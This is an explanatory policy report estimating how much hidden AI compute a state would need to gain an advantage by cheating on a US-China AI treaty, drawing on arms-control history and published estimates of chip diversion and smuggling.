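# How Much Covert Compute a State Would Need to Gain an Advantage by Cheating on an AI Agreement

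## The question, and the terms needed to answer it

Covert compute is computing power for artificial intelligence that a party to an international agreement holds or uses without the knowledge of the verifiers, the people who check compliance. Several groups have proposed treaties to limit how much compute anyone may use to train an AI system. A party could cheat on such a treaty by hiding some of its chips.

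Suppose two powers, say the United States and China, agree to such a limit. Each declares its AI chips and lets the other's inspectors into the data centres that house them. But one leaves chips with the combined speed of 100,000 H100s out of its declaration. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that has become the usual unit for comparing AI hardware. What could that country do with the undeclared chips?

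A state that cheats on an AI agreement might use its covert chips to train a model more capable than any the agreement permits, or to run many copies of a model it already has. It might also spend two years and about three billion dollars, and put the treaty at risk, for a model slightly worse than those its own companies rent out legally. The same chips could lead to any of these outcomes, depending on how long they run, how good the state's methods are, and what everyone else does in the meantime.

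The people designing the inspections would need to know which outcome is likely, because no inspectorate will account for every chip in the world. Verification has to be good enough to catch the smallest violation that matters. A system that reliably catches only hidden stockpiles of more than 100,000 chips is good enough if 100,000 chips would give a state no worthwhile advantage, but not if 10,000 are enough for something dangerous.

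As of October 2026, no such agreement is in force. Every figure for what a state would gain by cheating is therefore an estimate about a hypothetical case, even when it is based on measurements of real chips and models.

### Training, running and counting

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. Training is the computation that adjusts those numbers until the outputs are good. It begins with pre-training, which builds a general base model from an enormous amount of text and other data. Post-training then improves the base model, often through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training procedure reinforces whatever led to success. Inference means running the trained model to do work. A state trains a model once and can run it for years, but running more copies at the same time requires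 more chips.

Two units with similar names measure compute. FLOP, short for floating-point operations, is the number of arithmetic operations a job requires, and FLOP/s is the number a machine can perform per second. The difference is like that between distance and speed, and confusing the two makes any estimate meaningless.

Since chips differ in speed, analysts add them up in H100-equivalents (H100e). Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, define one H100e as 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, a common format for training. A stock of 100,000 H100e could be 100,000 H100s, or fewer than half as many of Nvidia's later B200s. The unit doesn't account for memory or the connections between chips. Scher and colleagues judge that memory also matters for training, but less than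 speed.

Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so they cannot run at peak speed for long. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a real workload achieves, and 40 per cent is a reasonable assumption for a large training run. At 40 per cent utilisation, 100,000 H100e perform about 4 × 10^19 operations per second, or 3.4 × 10^24 in a day.

A compute threshold is the amount of compute, measured in FLOP, above which the agreement forbids a training run or requires someone to approve and monitor it. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) gives two of the reasons for counting compute: inspectors can measure it, and only a few companies have much of it. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training, so they limit the size of the run instead.

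Compute is a proxy for capability, and the relationship between the two changes as researchers find ways to reach the same capability with fewer operations. Algorithmic efficiency describes how little compute a given capability requires with the methods available at the time. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some reference date. If methods have become three times as efficient since that date, a training run of 10^24 FLOP amounts to 3 × 10^24 FLOP of effective compute. A threshold written in plain FLOP does not account for these gains, so it permits a more capable model each year unless someone lowers it or slows the research.

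### Three sizes of hidden stock

This report uses reference stocks of 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 H100e. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and the rest of the server, the network and the cooling bring the total to roughly a kilowatt per chip, so the smallest stock would need about 10 megawatts. A real site full of H100s could well need 50% more, while newer chips do more work per watt and would need less. Scher and colleagues put the price of sixteen H100s at approximately $500,000 in 2025, or about $31,000 each.

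| Hidden stock | Power, at about 1 kW per H100e | Price of the chips alone, at 2025 prices | A comparable load or source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 10 MW | $0.3 billion | The homes of a small American town (about 8,000) |
| 100,000 H100e | 100 MW | $3 billion | The homes of a mid-sized city (about 80,000) |
| 1,000,000 H100e | 1,000 MW | $31 billion | The whole output of a large nuclear reactor |

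The smallest stock would fit in one unremarkable industrial building. The largest is a national infrastructure project that somebody has to keep out of sight, very likely by splitting it over many sites. Even so, a million is not a fanciful upper figure: Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China through 2025, against American export controls. (Getting a chip past a customs officer is a different feat from hiding a running data centre from treaty inspectors, so the number shows only that large quantities can go astray.)

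All three stocks are small, however, compared with what a great power could assemble openly. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* estimates around 27 million H100e for an all-out American national project. The middle stock is less than half of one per cent of that.

### A halt, or an agreed pace

The usefulness of a hidden stock of compute depends on the agreement it violates. Proposed agreements fall into two broad types. A halt agreement stops the development of more capable AI. A managed-pace agreement allows declared development to continue at a speed the parties agree on.

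The most detailed draft of a halt, published in November 2025, is by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that has long warned of human extinction from AI. A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a scale that some models of 2025 had already passed, and would have inspectors approve and monitor runs somewhat below it. A separate, lower limit would apply to further training of models that existed before the treaty. The coalition would locate existing chips, track new ones from the factory, and forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100e together outside a monitored facility. It would also ban research into better training methods, since better methods would make the limit on compute ineffective. People could keep using today's models. The halt might last decades, until the parties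 were satisfied that they could build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability at every mental task) without losing control of it.

The main example of a managed pace is *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group headed by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. The group calls its proposal Plan A. *AI 2040* is a year-by-year scenario in which the United States and China strike a deal in 2029 that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The two countries first declare their chips and stop training new models, for a couple of years according to Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance*. Training then resumes in monitored data centres, and companies must open their research to one another. A ceiling on capability rises in both countries at the same rate and at the same time, as Scott Alexander explains in *Introducing Plan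 A* (2026).

Neither document predicts an agreement. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their proposed agreement does not exist, and the AI Futures Project calls Plan A "a recommendation, not a prediction".

A cheating state's prospects differ greatly between the two types of agreement. Under a halt, the frontier, meaning the most capable AI that exists or that the agreement permits, stays fixed. A hidden project has as long as the treaty lasts to reach and pass it, so even slow progress eventually puts the project ahead. Under a managed pace, the frontier keeps advancing, and the cheating state has to chase it with a small fraction of the world's chips while the declared projects use most of the rest. The AI Futures Project counts this in favour of its own plan. It also doubts that a halt would last, and judges that even a well-implemented one "would plausibly collapse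 within a decade or so" into another race, in a passage that appears in *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, an unofficial digest from 2026.

A managed pace also has a drawback that a halt avoids. Legal projects keep producing better models and methods, and Plan A makes the methods public, so a hidden project's staff can read them too. The plan keeps the parameters of frontier models secret, partly because a covert project could otherwise use a strong model to speed up its own research. Continued legal progress therefore makes the frontier harder for a cheating state to catch, but also helps that state improve its own models. Which effect is larger depends partly on how much the hidden chips can do with the published methods. Plan A also begins with a halt of a couple of years, during which a covert project could start making whatever gains its hidden chips allow against a frontier that isn't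 moving.

Hiding chips is only one way to defect. A state can also leave the agreement and race to a forbidden capability before others respond, which arms controllers call breakout. It may be able to do this with legal chips, since declared compute (the chips a state has reported and opened to monitoring) can be switched to forbidden work as soon as inspectors leave. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this problem. If their treaty required the destruction of existing chips and factories, a defector might need a decade or more to rebuild. Because it leaves the chips in place, the warning could be short, and they rely on detection and a firm response. Plan A would have each power build its new data centres in countries within its rival's reach (China's in Canada, America's in Mongolia), on the theory that the owner would destroy them rather than let the rival seize them. A covert stock of chips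 is outside any such arrangement, so it survives the breakdown of the deal, and that may be a good part of its value.

### From chips to advantage

Between a warehouse of undeclared chips and a strategic gain lies a chain of steps:

chips → training FLOP → capability → copies in use → advantage

The first step is little more than multiplying the number of chips by their speed, utilisation and running time. At the assumed 40 per cent utilisation, the middle stock passes MIRI's 10^24 FLOP line in about seven hours and the smallest in about three days. Anyone who has hidden a stock of this size can therefore easily break the letter of a halt agreement, and little can be inferred from such a breach about what a state has gained.

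Estimating capability from FLOP requires evidence about models and can't be done by arithmetic alone. Larger training runs have generally produced more capable systems, but the size of the gain has to be estimated by fitting curves to past results, and improvements in algorithmic efficiency shift those curves every year. The estimate also assumes that AI will continue to need large numbers of chips. Scher and colleagues say that their treaty depends on this assumption and that a way to build AI with fewer chips would weaken it.

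Once the state has trained a capable model, it needs chips to run it. It can use the hidden chips that trained the model for inference, but a chip running copies of the model can't train a successor at the same time, so the state has to choose between the two uses or alternate. The number of copies the chips can run, and how fast those copies work, determine whether the state has a few clever assistants or something closer to a second research establishment.

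The uncertainties compound from step to step. If three of the steps are each uncertain by a factor of three, the final estimate could be off by a factor of 27 if all the errors point the same way, or by about seven if, as is more likely, they are independent. A factor of seven is most of the gap between one reference stock and the next.

The last step, from copies at work to an advantage over a rival, has the least data behind it. It also can't be calculated by multiplication, because it depends on what the state wants the copies for and how the rival can respond.

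## What counts as a meaningful advantage

Arms controllers argued over how much cheating matters long before anyone proposed counting AI chips. In December 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the INF Treaty, which banned their ground-based intermediate-range missiles, and the US Senate then had to judge whether the Soviets could get away with keeping some. Paul Nitze, a veteran negotiator, testified for the Reagan administration. According to *INF Treaty Safeguards Unprecedented*, a press report of his testimony, he conceded that no verification regime could find every missile. But he argued that the Soviets could maintain a militarily significant secret force only at great cost and risk, and that it would become less reliable over time because they couldn't flight-test it.

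Under the Nitze standard, verification is effective if it detects any militarily significant violation in time for the other side to respond. The CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence*, on the same treaty, adds that a rival who expects detection and a response is less likely to cheat. Verification can meet the Nitze standard while missing violations that are not militarily significant. William Colby, a former head of the CIA, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the Soviets could hide "a single weapon, or several weapons" but not an effective military force (Los Angeles Times, 1988).

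Hidden chips are a harder case than hidden missiles. A state can test a hidden AI model every day inside the building that houses it, whereas nobody can flight-test a missile in secret. A state that has trained one good model can also copy it onto as many suitable chips as it owns, which it can't do with a missile.

Even for missiles, people disagreed about what was significant. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* held that Soviet violations "often have been militarily significant" and gave a new intercontinental missile, the SS-25, as an example. Allan Krass, who wrote a 1985 book on verification for SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, traced such disagreements to military doctrine. In the 1960s and 1970s, American officials wanted "adequate" verification because they thought marginal changes hardly mattered when both sides had enormous arsenals. By the 1980s they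 wanted "effective" verification because they saw value in even a marginal superiority, or the appearance of one. Krass concluded from almost forty years of experience that a verification system could remain workable only if the standard was to detect significant violations in time.

### Three inspections or seven

The nuclear test ban talks show how little science can settle the matter. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted the right to visit suspicious sites in the Soviet Union. In August 1960, according to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*, the Americans suggested 20 inspections and the Soviets proposed three. The Soviets withdrew their offer in 1961 and called the inspectors spies. By February 1963 the Americans had come down to seven, and the Soviets said they might accept two or three.

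One Soviet negotiator, Kuznetsov, denied that the number had any scientific basis (State Department, *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*). Members of the Kennedy administration could not agree among themselves on the right number either (State Department, *Summary of Print Volume VII*). In *Proving the Negative*, an essay on what arms control can teach AI negotiators, Daley (2026) argues that each number was a political judgement about how much uncertainty a government should accept. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed with Britain on 5 August 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in outer space, but not underground (National Security Archive, 2003).

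Part of the argument concerned cavity decoupling, in which a state muffles a nuclear test by setting it off in a large underground hole. The physics was sound, but how well the method would work in practice depended on the geology and on what other traces the digging would leave. According to Daley, opponents of a ban could pick the assumptions that favoured the evader, while supporters could stress the difficulty of the method and the consequences of getting caught. An AI treaty will probably lead to the same argument about training methods that nobody has invented yet.

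Writers on AI verification have in substance adopted Nitze's standard. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) calls for inspectors to detect a violation before the state gains "any meaningful unauthorized advantage", which leaves open how much advantage is meaningful. The nuclear record suggests that timing matters as much as size. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) found that the strongest verification systems have had no known major failures, but that an earlier system, designed around declared nuclear facilities, repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Iraq nearly built a bomb despite inspections. In each case the state abandoned its programme, or somebody discovered it, before it produced a weapon, but most governments would want a wider margin for AI.

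### Five aims, and two kinds of requirement

Nuclear inspectors have a set quantity of material to look for, but no such figure exists for chips, partly because it would depend on what the cheating state wants.

Some aims have a relative requirement, meaning that the state needs a certain share of the compute that rivals use. If H is the hidden stock and R is the stock behind the leading declared project, H/R must exceed some minimum. Other aims have an absolute requirement, meaning that they take a fixed amount of computation regardless of what anyone else does. H × T must then exceed that amount, where T is how long the chips run. The state can therefore make up for having fewer chips by running them longer. A job that takes 100,000 H100e one month would take 10,000 H100e about ten months. Waiting doesn't help the state meet a relative requirement, and it makes the requirement harder to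 meet if R is growing.

| What the state wants | Compute needed | What changes the requirement |
|---|---|---|
| To match the frontier | Relative | Growth in declared projects' compute |
| To come close to the frontier | Relative, but a smaller share | The same growth, and the gap the state can put up with |
| To pass a frontier that others have frozen | Absolute | Better training methods |
| To gain one dangerous capability | Absolute | Better methods; rivals' defences affect what the capability is worth |
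| To automate AI research and pull ahead | Absolute to start, then relative | How fast rivals are advancing |

The difference between the two kinds can be enormous. *Introducing Plan A* gives 1.5 per cent as the share of existing chips that the parties might fail to find. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a critique from Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, calculates from the plan's own figures that total compute would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. A hidden stock that started at 1.5 per cent of the total and never grew would fall to 0.015 per cent by 2033 and 0.00015 per cent by 2040. That would be far too little for a state trying to match the frontier, but for a state that needs a fixed quantity of training, the chips would be as useful as on the first day, as long as they still worked.

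An aim can also change from one kind to the other. Plan A pauses training at the start and again in the mid-2030s, when models are about as capable as the best human experts. During a pause the frontier stops moving, so matching it takes a fixed amount of computation, even though rivals keep adding chips. That amount may be very large by the second pause, because the plan raises capability mainly through bigger training runs.

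To automate AI research, the state first needs a model that can do the research and enough chips to run it and test its ideas. After that, its advantage depends on how fast its research moves compared with everyone else's.

A single dangerous capability, such as finding flaws in a rival's software, comes closest to a purely absolute requirement, because the model either finds the flaws or it doesn't. But the flaws are useful only until the rival fixes them, so the same model could do serious harm to one country but only minor harm to another.

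### 100,000 hidden chips under two treaties

In the online discussion after the AI Futures Project announced *AI 2040*, Daniel Kokotajlo made the most direct argument about how these requirements differ between agreements. A reader had asked why the parties should not go further than Plan A by destroying many of the existing chips, the factories and the machines that print the most advanced circuits, and scattering the teams who know how to build them. The reader estimated that if the deal then collapsed, it would take 10 to 20 years to rebuild the industry and train advanced AI again.

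Kokotajlo thought a halt that dismantled chip production might be as good as Plan A or better, but he worried about covert projects. He argued that a covert project with 100,000 chips gives little strategic advantage under Plan A but might give a meaningful one under such a halt.

He explains his reasoning for the managed pace at more length in an interview, 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. He argues that the speed of AI progress depends heavily on compute, so if nearly all compute is in declared data centres, the rest is too small to beat the declared projects, at least within a couple of years. He grants that the hidden chips could do "all sorts of things" over decades, but under Plan A the declared projects would keep advancing in that time.

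For the halt, he sketched a scenario set in 2040. The world has got used to life without the chip industry, and negotiations over how to restart AI safely are making no progress. A hidden project has been improving its methods since 2030 and can now do the same work with a tenth or a hundredth of the compute. With nobody else trying, it is a few years from fully automating AI research, and superintelligence would probably follow a few years later.

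Dismantling chips and factories matters in this scenario because rivals can no longer fall back on them. Under a halt that leaves the chips in place, a country that discovers the hidden project can restart its own research with far more chips. Epoch AI considers 27 million H100e possible for an all-out American project, which is 270 times the hidden project's 100,000. If rivals have no chips or factories left, those 100,000 H100e could be the largest AI cluster on Earth.

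The managed-pace half of the argument assumes that the rivals' permitted models will stay better than anything the hidden project can train, even though the project's staff can read the published methods. It also assumes that the rivals will use those models for defence. A better model used only to answer customers' questions does not make the power grid more secure, and an attacker with a worse model can still exploit unpatched software.

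Another assumption concerns whether the declared projects may use their speed. Kokotajlo says that anyone who thinks a hidden project could reach superintelligence in two years should expect the declared projects, with all their chips, to need only a few months. That follows, but Plan A forbids the declared projects from trying to build superintelligence that quickly, so their greater speed protects nobody while they obey the treaty and another state cheats. Once they detect the hidden project, they could use that speed to overtake it, but only by starting the uncontrolled race that the treaty is meant to prevent.

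In the same discussion, the reader who had proposed dismantling also challenged the part of the argument about a halt, replying that AI chips mostly fail after about five years of use. If so, a project that starts in 2030 would have few working chips by 2040 unless it hid spares, because the factories that could make new ones would be gone. This seems to be the strongest point against Kokotajlo's story, which needs ten years of steady research. The reader also guessed that spies would have an over 70 per cent chance of finding the project, and expected that countries willing to blow up their own chip factories would then bomb it. Kokotajlo's side has no firmer estimate of the chance of discovery.

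The reader's other objection was that a superior AI does not conquer anything by itself. Unless it can design a weapon that needs almost no industry, its owners have to build robots, factories and drones, which would be conspicuous in a world without advanced computing. Under Plan A the robots and data centres already exist, so a state with a secretly superior model could plan to seize a few per cent of the declared clusters and have an army of machines for the model to direct. On this view, a halt makes it easier to build the best model in the world but harder to do much with it.

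Both sides may be right, since Kokotajlo is mostly talking about capability and his critic about power. The argument shows that 100,000 chips are far more likely to produce the world's leading model under a long halt than under a managed pace, but not that the cheating state comes out ahead. Kokotajlo said he didn't find it obvious how such a case would go. *Additional research for Plan A*, the project's list of open problems, calls the team's modelling of covert projects a best guess and says members had different intuitions about it.

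### When coming close is enough

A state that hides chips while the pace of AI development is managed will most likely end up with a model somewhat worse than the permitted ones. That model would be worthless for ordinary purposes, because Plan A makes the permitted models available to everyone in the world and the state could legally use a better one.

In Plan A, however, AIs from other companies and countries monitor the frontier models, so a government can't ask those models for help with a cyberattack or with a weapon it has promised not to build. It might well prefer a private model that is a year or two behind. Even that model would be a meaningful advantage if it could already do the job and the victim's defences couldn't yet stop it.

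The other case is that the agreement collapses. Plan A relies on each power being able to destroy the other's new data centres. If they carried out the threat, much of the frontier AI capacity would be lost, and a hidden project that had been a distant second could become a leader overnight. Both sides would still have some chips in storage, but in very unequal amounts. By Forethought's account of the plan, China would have about half as much compute as the United States in 2040, but only a tenth as much after the data centres were destroyed. A hidden stock would therefore help China more after a breakdown than before it, and China would have more reason than the United States to keep one.

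### Whether a small lead lasts

How much covert compute matters depends on whether a small lead can become decisive. Forethought takes this possibility seriously. Its critique reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion (AI research that speeds itself up as the AI improves) about five times faster. With the compute that Plan A would build up, a project that secretly broke the rules could develop superintelligence within a week and gain an advantage that no rival could reverse.

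That warning concerns a state that misuses its declared data centres. A project using a hidden stock would be much slower. If the same rule holds in reverse, which nobody has tested, a project with a hundredth of the compute would take about 25 times as long. An explosion that takes a week in the declared data centres would take the hidden project about six months, and one that takes a year would take it 25 years. So a small hidden stock could give a state a sudden, decisive lead only if the explosion would be extremely fast with abundant compute. Kokotajlo draws the same connection, and adds that anyone who believes in explosions that fast should be even more frightened of the present situation, with no treaty.

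Others expect advantage to accumulate slowly, because a country has to put AI to use throughout its economy and armed forces before it becomes stronger. *Introducing Plan A* gives an example: if the American economy grew by 150 per cent a year and China's by 100 per cent, America's would grow ninefold relative to China's in ten years. Even with such extreme growth rates and such a large gap between them, that advantage takes a decade to build. In a scenario from a paper on international security published by OpenAI, AI makes research on undersea sensors ten times faster by 2030, but the threat to missile submarines, which depend on being hard to find, arrives around 2040, so a rival would have years to notice and adapt.

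The slow view seems right for anything that requires factories, fleets or a larger economy. It is much less convincing for software, which a state can copy and use the same day. A government that accepts the slow view can tolerate fairly large hidden stocks of compute, much as officials in the 1970s tolerated a few extra missiles. One that fears a fast explosion will treat even small stocks as significant. Daley points out that the fast view also makes agreement harder to reach, because a country that expects to gain a permanent lead has little reason to accept monitoring.

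The two views also imply different deadlines for inspectors. If advantage comes slowly, inspectors can find a hidden project after it has trained its model and still leave time for a response. If it comes fast, they have to find the project during training. Once the state has finished the model and copied it elsewhere, detection still provides information but, as Daley argues, comes too late to serve as a warning.

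## How many chips each way of cheating could supply

Published estimates of how many chips a state could hide range from 10,000 H100e to nearly 3 million, which includes all three reference stocks. The highest estimates are for a 2029 world with about ten times as much AI compute as existed at the end of 2025. Most of the central estimates are between a fraction of 1 per cent and 5 per cent of the world's compute at the time.

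A state could hold back chips before the agreement starts, smuggle them in, or exploit gaps in ownership records. It could also try to make chips in secret, or pool older and consumer chips that the agreement doesn't track. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues for tracking the chips themselves rather than data centres, since a state can probably hide many small clusters "if they have the chips to begin with".

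### Chips held back before the start

The AI Futures Project has made the most explicit forecast of diversion before an agreement. It assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal, that the United States carries out the countermeasures in Plan A, and that both act competently. It estimates that China could then hold between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute on the first day of the deal without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. This is an 80 per cent range, so there is roughly a one in ten chance of a larger share. The 1.5 per cent mentioned in *Introducing Plan A* is therefore closer to a bad case than to the expected one.

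In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029, so the range is 200,000 to 2.8 million. The project's median is near 1.5 million, or 0.75 per cent of the world total. One of the project's researchers says the median doesn't account for the chance of detection, and the covert project in one branch of the scenario has only about 500,000 H100e. These figures date from around the scenario's release in July 2026. According to the Japanese website Timewell, the authors were still updating its supplements in late September, so the current figures may differ.

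A median of 1.5 million sounds like a great many chips to lose. But growth from about 20 million H100e at the end of 2025 to 200 million three years later means that the world's stock roughly doubles every year, so factories would turn out something like 100 million in the year before the deal. China would have to divert about 1.5 per cent of that output. (It would be a larger share of the chips that China itself buys or makes.)

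A researcher at MIRI offered a broader guess in reply to the objection that countries would cheat on the institute's proposed halt. The researcher guessed that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100e would escape inspectors even after a determined search, including chips hidden beforehand and pooled consumer hardware. The range is not based on a model, and the researcher prefaced it with "Nobody knows". The researcher expects the number to shrink as the search continues and old chips fail.

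### Smuggled chips

Smuggling is the route with the most known cases. Epoch AI estimated how many restricted chips reached China through 2025 from both supply and demand in the trade.

At the export end, Epoch AI collected indictments and press investigations that allege the diversion of about 282,000 H100e. Two cases account for nearly 90 per cent of the total. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, or about 141,000 H100e, and reporters could not account for another 111,000 H100e at Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Epoch AI reduced the figures because courts have not yet tested many of the allegations and some chips may never have arrived. It then scaled them up to include undetected smuggling, assuming that journalists and the authorities had found about a quarter of the diverted chips, though anything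 from 10 to 80 per cent seemed plausible. It based this assumption partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The resulting median estimate was about 530,000 H100e.

Epoch AI also made an estimate from the Chinese end, multiplying the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024 it assumed 38 to 150 dealers, each selling 200 to 12,000 chips a year. With an allowance for buyers who bypass the dealers, the median for the whole period was about 700,000 H100e. The final estimate, from a simulation that averaged the two approaches, has a median of 660,000 and a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That median is about 3 per cent of the world's stock and a third of China's.

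The two approaches agree fairly well, but both depend on a guess about unobserved trade. The final range is also narrower than either input range, which Epoch AI notes is partly a result of the averaging. Treating 1.6 million as a ceiling would therefore be risky.

Other estimates offer only limited independent support. Grunewald and Fist, of the Center for a New American Security, estimate that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk estimates 452,000 H100e for 2024 and 2025 together. Zakaria started from Grunewald and Fist's figure, and Epoch AI took its method of counting dealers from their work. If that method is badly wrong, all three estimates are less reliable.

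Documented cases account for very few chips. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that traces illicit trade through public records, found Chinese universities and research institutes buying at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips in about six months. It also identified 50 diverted shipments between 2023 and 2025 worth about $13.4 million, or about 450 chips if each cost $30,000. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume, but any estimate in the hundreds of thousands of chips still rests mostly on inference.

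### What smuggling says about a treaty

Evading export controls is in some ways much easier than evading a treaty. The United States imposed the controls against the wishes of the receiving country, where selling the chips isn't illegal, so the owner of a smuggled chip has little need to hide it from the local authorities once it arrives. Under an agreement, a covert chip would have to stay hidden from inspectors for as long as it ran.

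Smuggling also follows commercial demand. Sales of smuggled chips boomed in the spring of 2025, after Washington restricted the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules. The Financial Times reported that smugglers moved more than $1 billion worth of AI chips between April and July of that year. The buyers were separate companies rather than a single national project, and one dealer told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. A government would have to combine a great many such orders to reach even the middle reference stock.

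Other differences favour a government cheating on the agreement. Smugglers have to advertise to find customers, which helps reporters find them, but a government diverting chips for its own use doesn't. It can also use its own budget and intelligence services. Chips smuggled before the agreement starts will already be in the country and outside the exporter's records, so a government that knows where they are could leave them out of its declaration. The smuggling estimate may therefore be more useful as a measure of chips available to hide on the first day than as a forecast of later smuggling.

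### Chips missing from the records

Inspectors could also try to estimate how many chips are missing by subtracting the chips they can trace from the chips that factories have made. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) do this roughly with public data in *How to Catch a GPU*. Of 20.2 million AI chips in the world, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. The other 4.5 million include 1.12 million attributed to China and 3.36 million that belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave on the order of a million. They treat that number as an approximate upper bound on the largest hidden cluster.

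Their count is in chips, not H100e, but the difference is probably small on average. Epoch AI calculates that 660,000 H100e is 3 per cent of the world's stock, so the whole stock is about 22 million H100e, or close to one H100e per chip. The missing chips could be faster or slower than the average.

Some of the million missing chips are probably smuggled chips. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had obtained about 1.2 million H100e through legal purchases and domestic production, close to the 1.12 million that Koopmanschap and Barten attribute to China. The smuggled chips would then mostly be among the other 3.36 million, recorded under a foreign buyer or no buyer at all. Adding the smuggling estimate to the million missing chips would count many of the smuggled chips twice.

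A ceiling of a million chips seems shaky, because inspectors could know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Public researchers have located the buildings that house only about 15 per cent of the world's AI chips, though they were looking only for the largest sites. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, according to reporting that Epoch AI quotes, but Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The roughly 50,000 missing processors had a known owner. The gap may have an innocent explanation, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that no processors were diverted, but a treaty inspector would face the same problem.

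The bound could also be far too high. Most chips with no recorded owner presumably belong to ordinary businesses that have had no reason to report them. A law requiring registration would reveal many of these chips.

### Secret factories, old chips and gaming cards

Secret production could supply almost no chips at present. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that nobody can build a covert factory for frontier AI chips, now or in the coming years, because it would be too large and complex. One company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes all the machines that print the most advanced circuits, and three firms make the fast memory that AI chips use. If much smaller amounts of compute became dangerous, a simpler secret factory might be worth building, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect it to be easier to find than the data centre it supplied.

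A known factory that underreports its output is a more realistic worry. If a plant made a million H100e a year and left one per cent out of its reports, the state would gain 10,000 H100e a year, enough for the smallest reference stock. This is a practical concern in China, where the domestic chip industry is growing, because an outside supplier's sales records would not reveal the missing chips.

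Older AI chips are easier to obtain and still useful. The Institute for Progress (IFP) in Washington reports that Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, held just over half as much installed compute in December 2025 as the newer Blackwell generation. An agreement that tracked only Blackwells would miss more than a third of the two generations' combined compute. IFP also reports that companies have kept using past generations to train frontier models for roughly four years. The A100, the H100's predecessor, counts as about a third of an H100e, so 30,000 of them would match the smallest reference stock in speed.

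High-end gaming cards convert to H100s at a similar rate. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) equates 100 of them with 33 H100s in computing power. A state would need about 30,000 cards to match 10,000 H100e, and about 3 million to match the largest reference stock. This comparison overstates the cards' value for large training runs, because they have less memory and slower connections than chips designed for that purpose.

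Nobody knows how many gaming cards a state could gather unnoticed. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer chips out of their analysis, and the MIRI researcher considers buying gaming cards in bulk and modifying them very susceptible to detection. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains that Plan A regulates the high-powered chips made for AI and mostly leaves consumer hardware alone.

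A state could also cheat by gathering the small sets of chips, up to 16 H100e each, that MIRI's draft treaty allows outside monitored facilities. It would need 625 full sets to reach 10,000 H100e and 6,250 to reach 100,000. Scher and colleagues say the limit might have to come down, for example to eight H100e, which would double the number of sets needed.

### Why the estimates differ

| Route | Amount, in H100e | Share of world stock | Date of the figure | Source |
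|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diversion in the year before a deal | 200,000 to 2.8 million; median about 1.5 million before detection | 0.1 to 1.4% | Made in 2026, about 2029 | AI Futures Project |
| Smuggling into China | 290,000 to 1.6 million; median 660,000 | 1.3 to 7% | End of 2025 | Epoch AI |
| Chips never accounted for | Zero to roughly 1 million (counted in chips) | Up to about 5% | 2026 | Koopmanschap and Barten |
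| Secret production | About zero from a hidden factory; no estimate for underreported output | About zero | 2026 | Koopmanschap and Barten |
| Pooled older or consumer chips | No estimate of the total; about 3 gaming cards per H100e | Unknown | 2025 | *Verifying International Agreements on AI* |
| Everything that escapes a halt agreement | 10,000 to 500,000 | 0.05 to 2.5% | After November 2025 | A MIRI researcher |

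The shares in the first row are out of the scenario's 200 million H100e, and those for smuggling, missing chips and the halt are out of a world stock of 20 to 22 million H100e.

Measured in chips, the AI Futures Project's estimate looks far more pessimistic than the MIRI researcher's, since its median is three times the top of the researcher's range. Most of that difference arises because the AI Futures Project's estimate is for a later date, when the total stock of chips is larger. The same 0.75 per cent share of a stock of 20 million H100e would be 150,000 H100e, well inside the MIRI range. The two groups nearly agree on the share, even though they disagree so much about which treaty to sign.

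The rest of the variation comes from what each estimate counts. The smuggling figure counts chips that crossed a border, most of which are presumably running in ordinary Chinese companies. The AI Futures figure counts chips that a government has set aside. Koopmanschap and Barten's million counts chips missing from public records worldwide, but an intelligence agency would have better records and an inspectorate could demand the companies' own. Only the MIRI range is meant to estimate how many chips would stay hidden after such checks.

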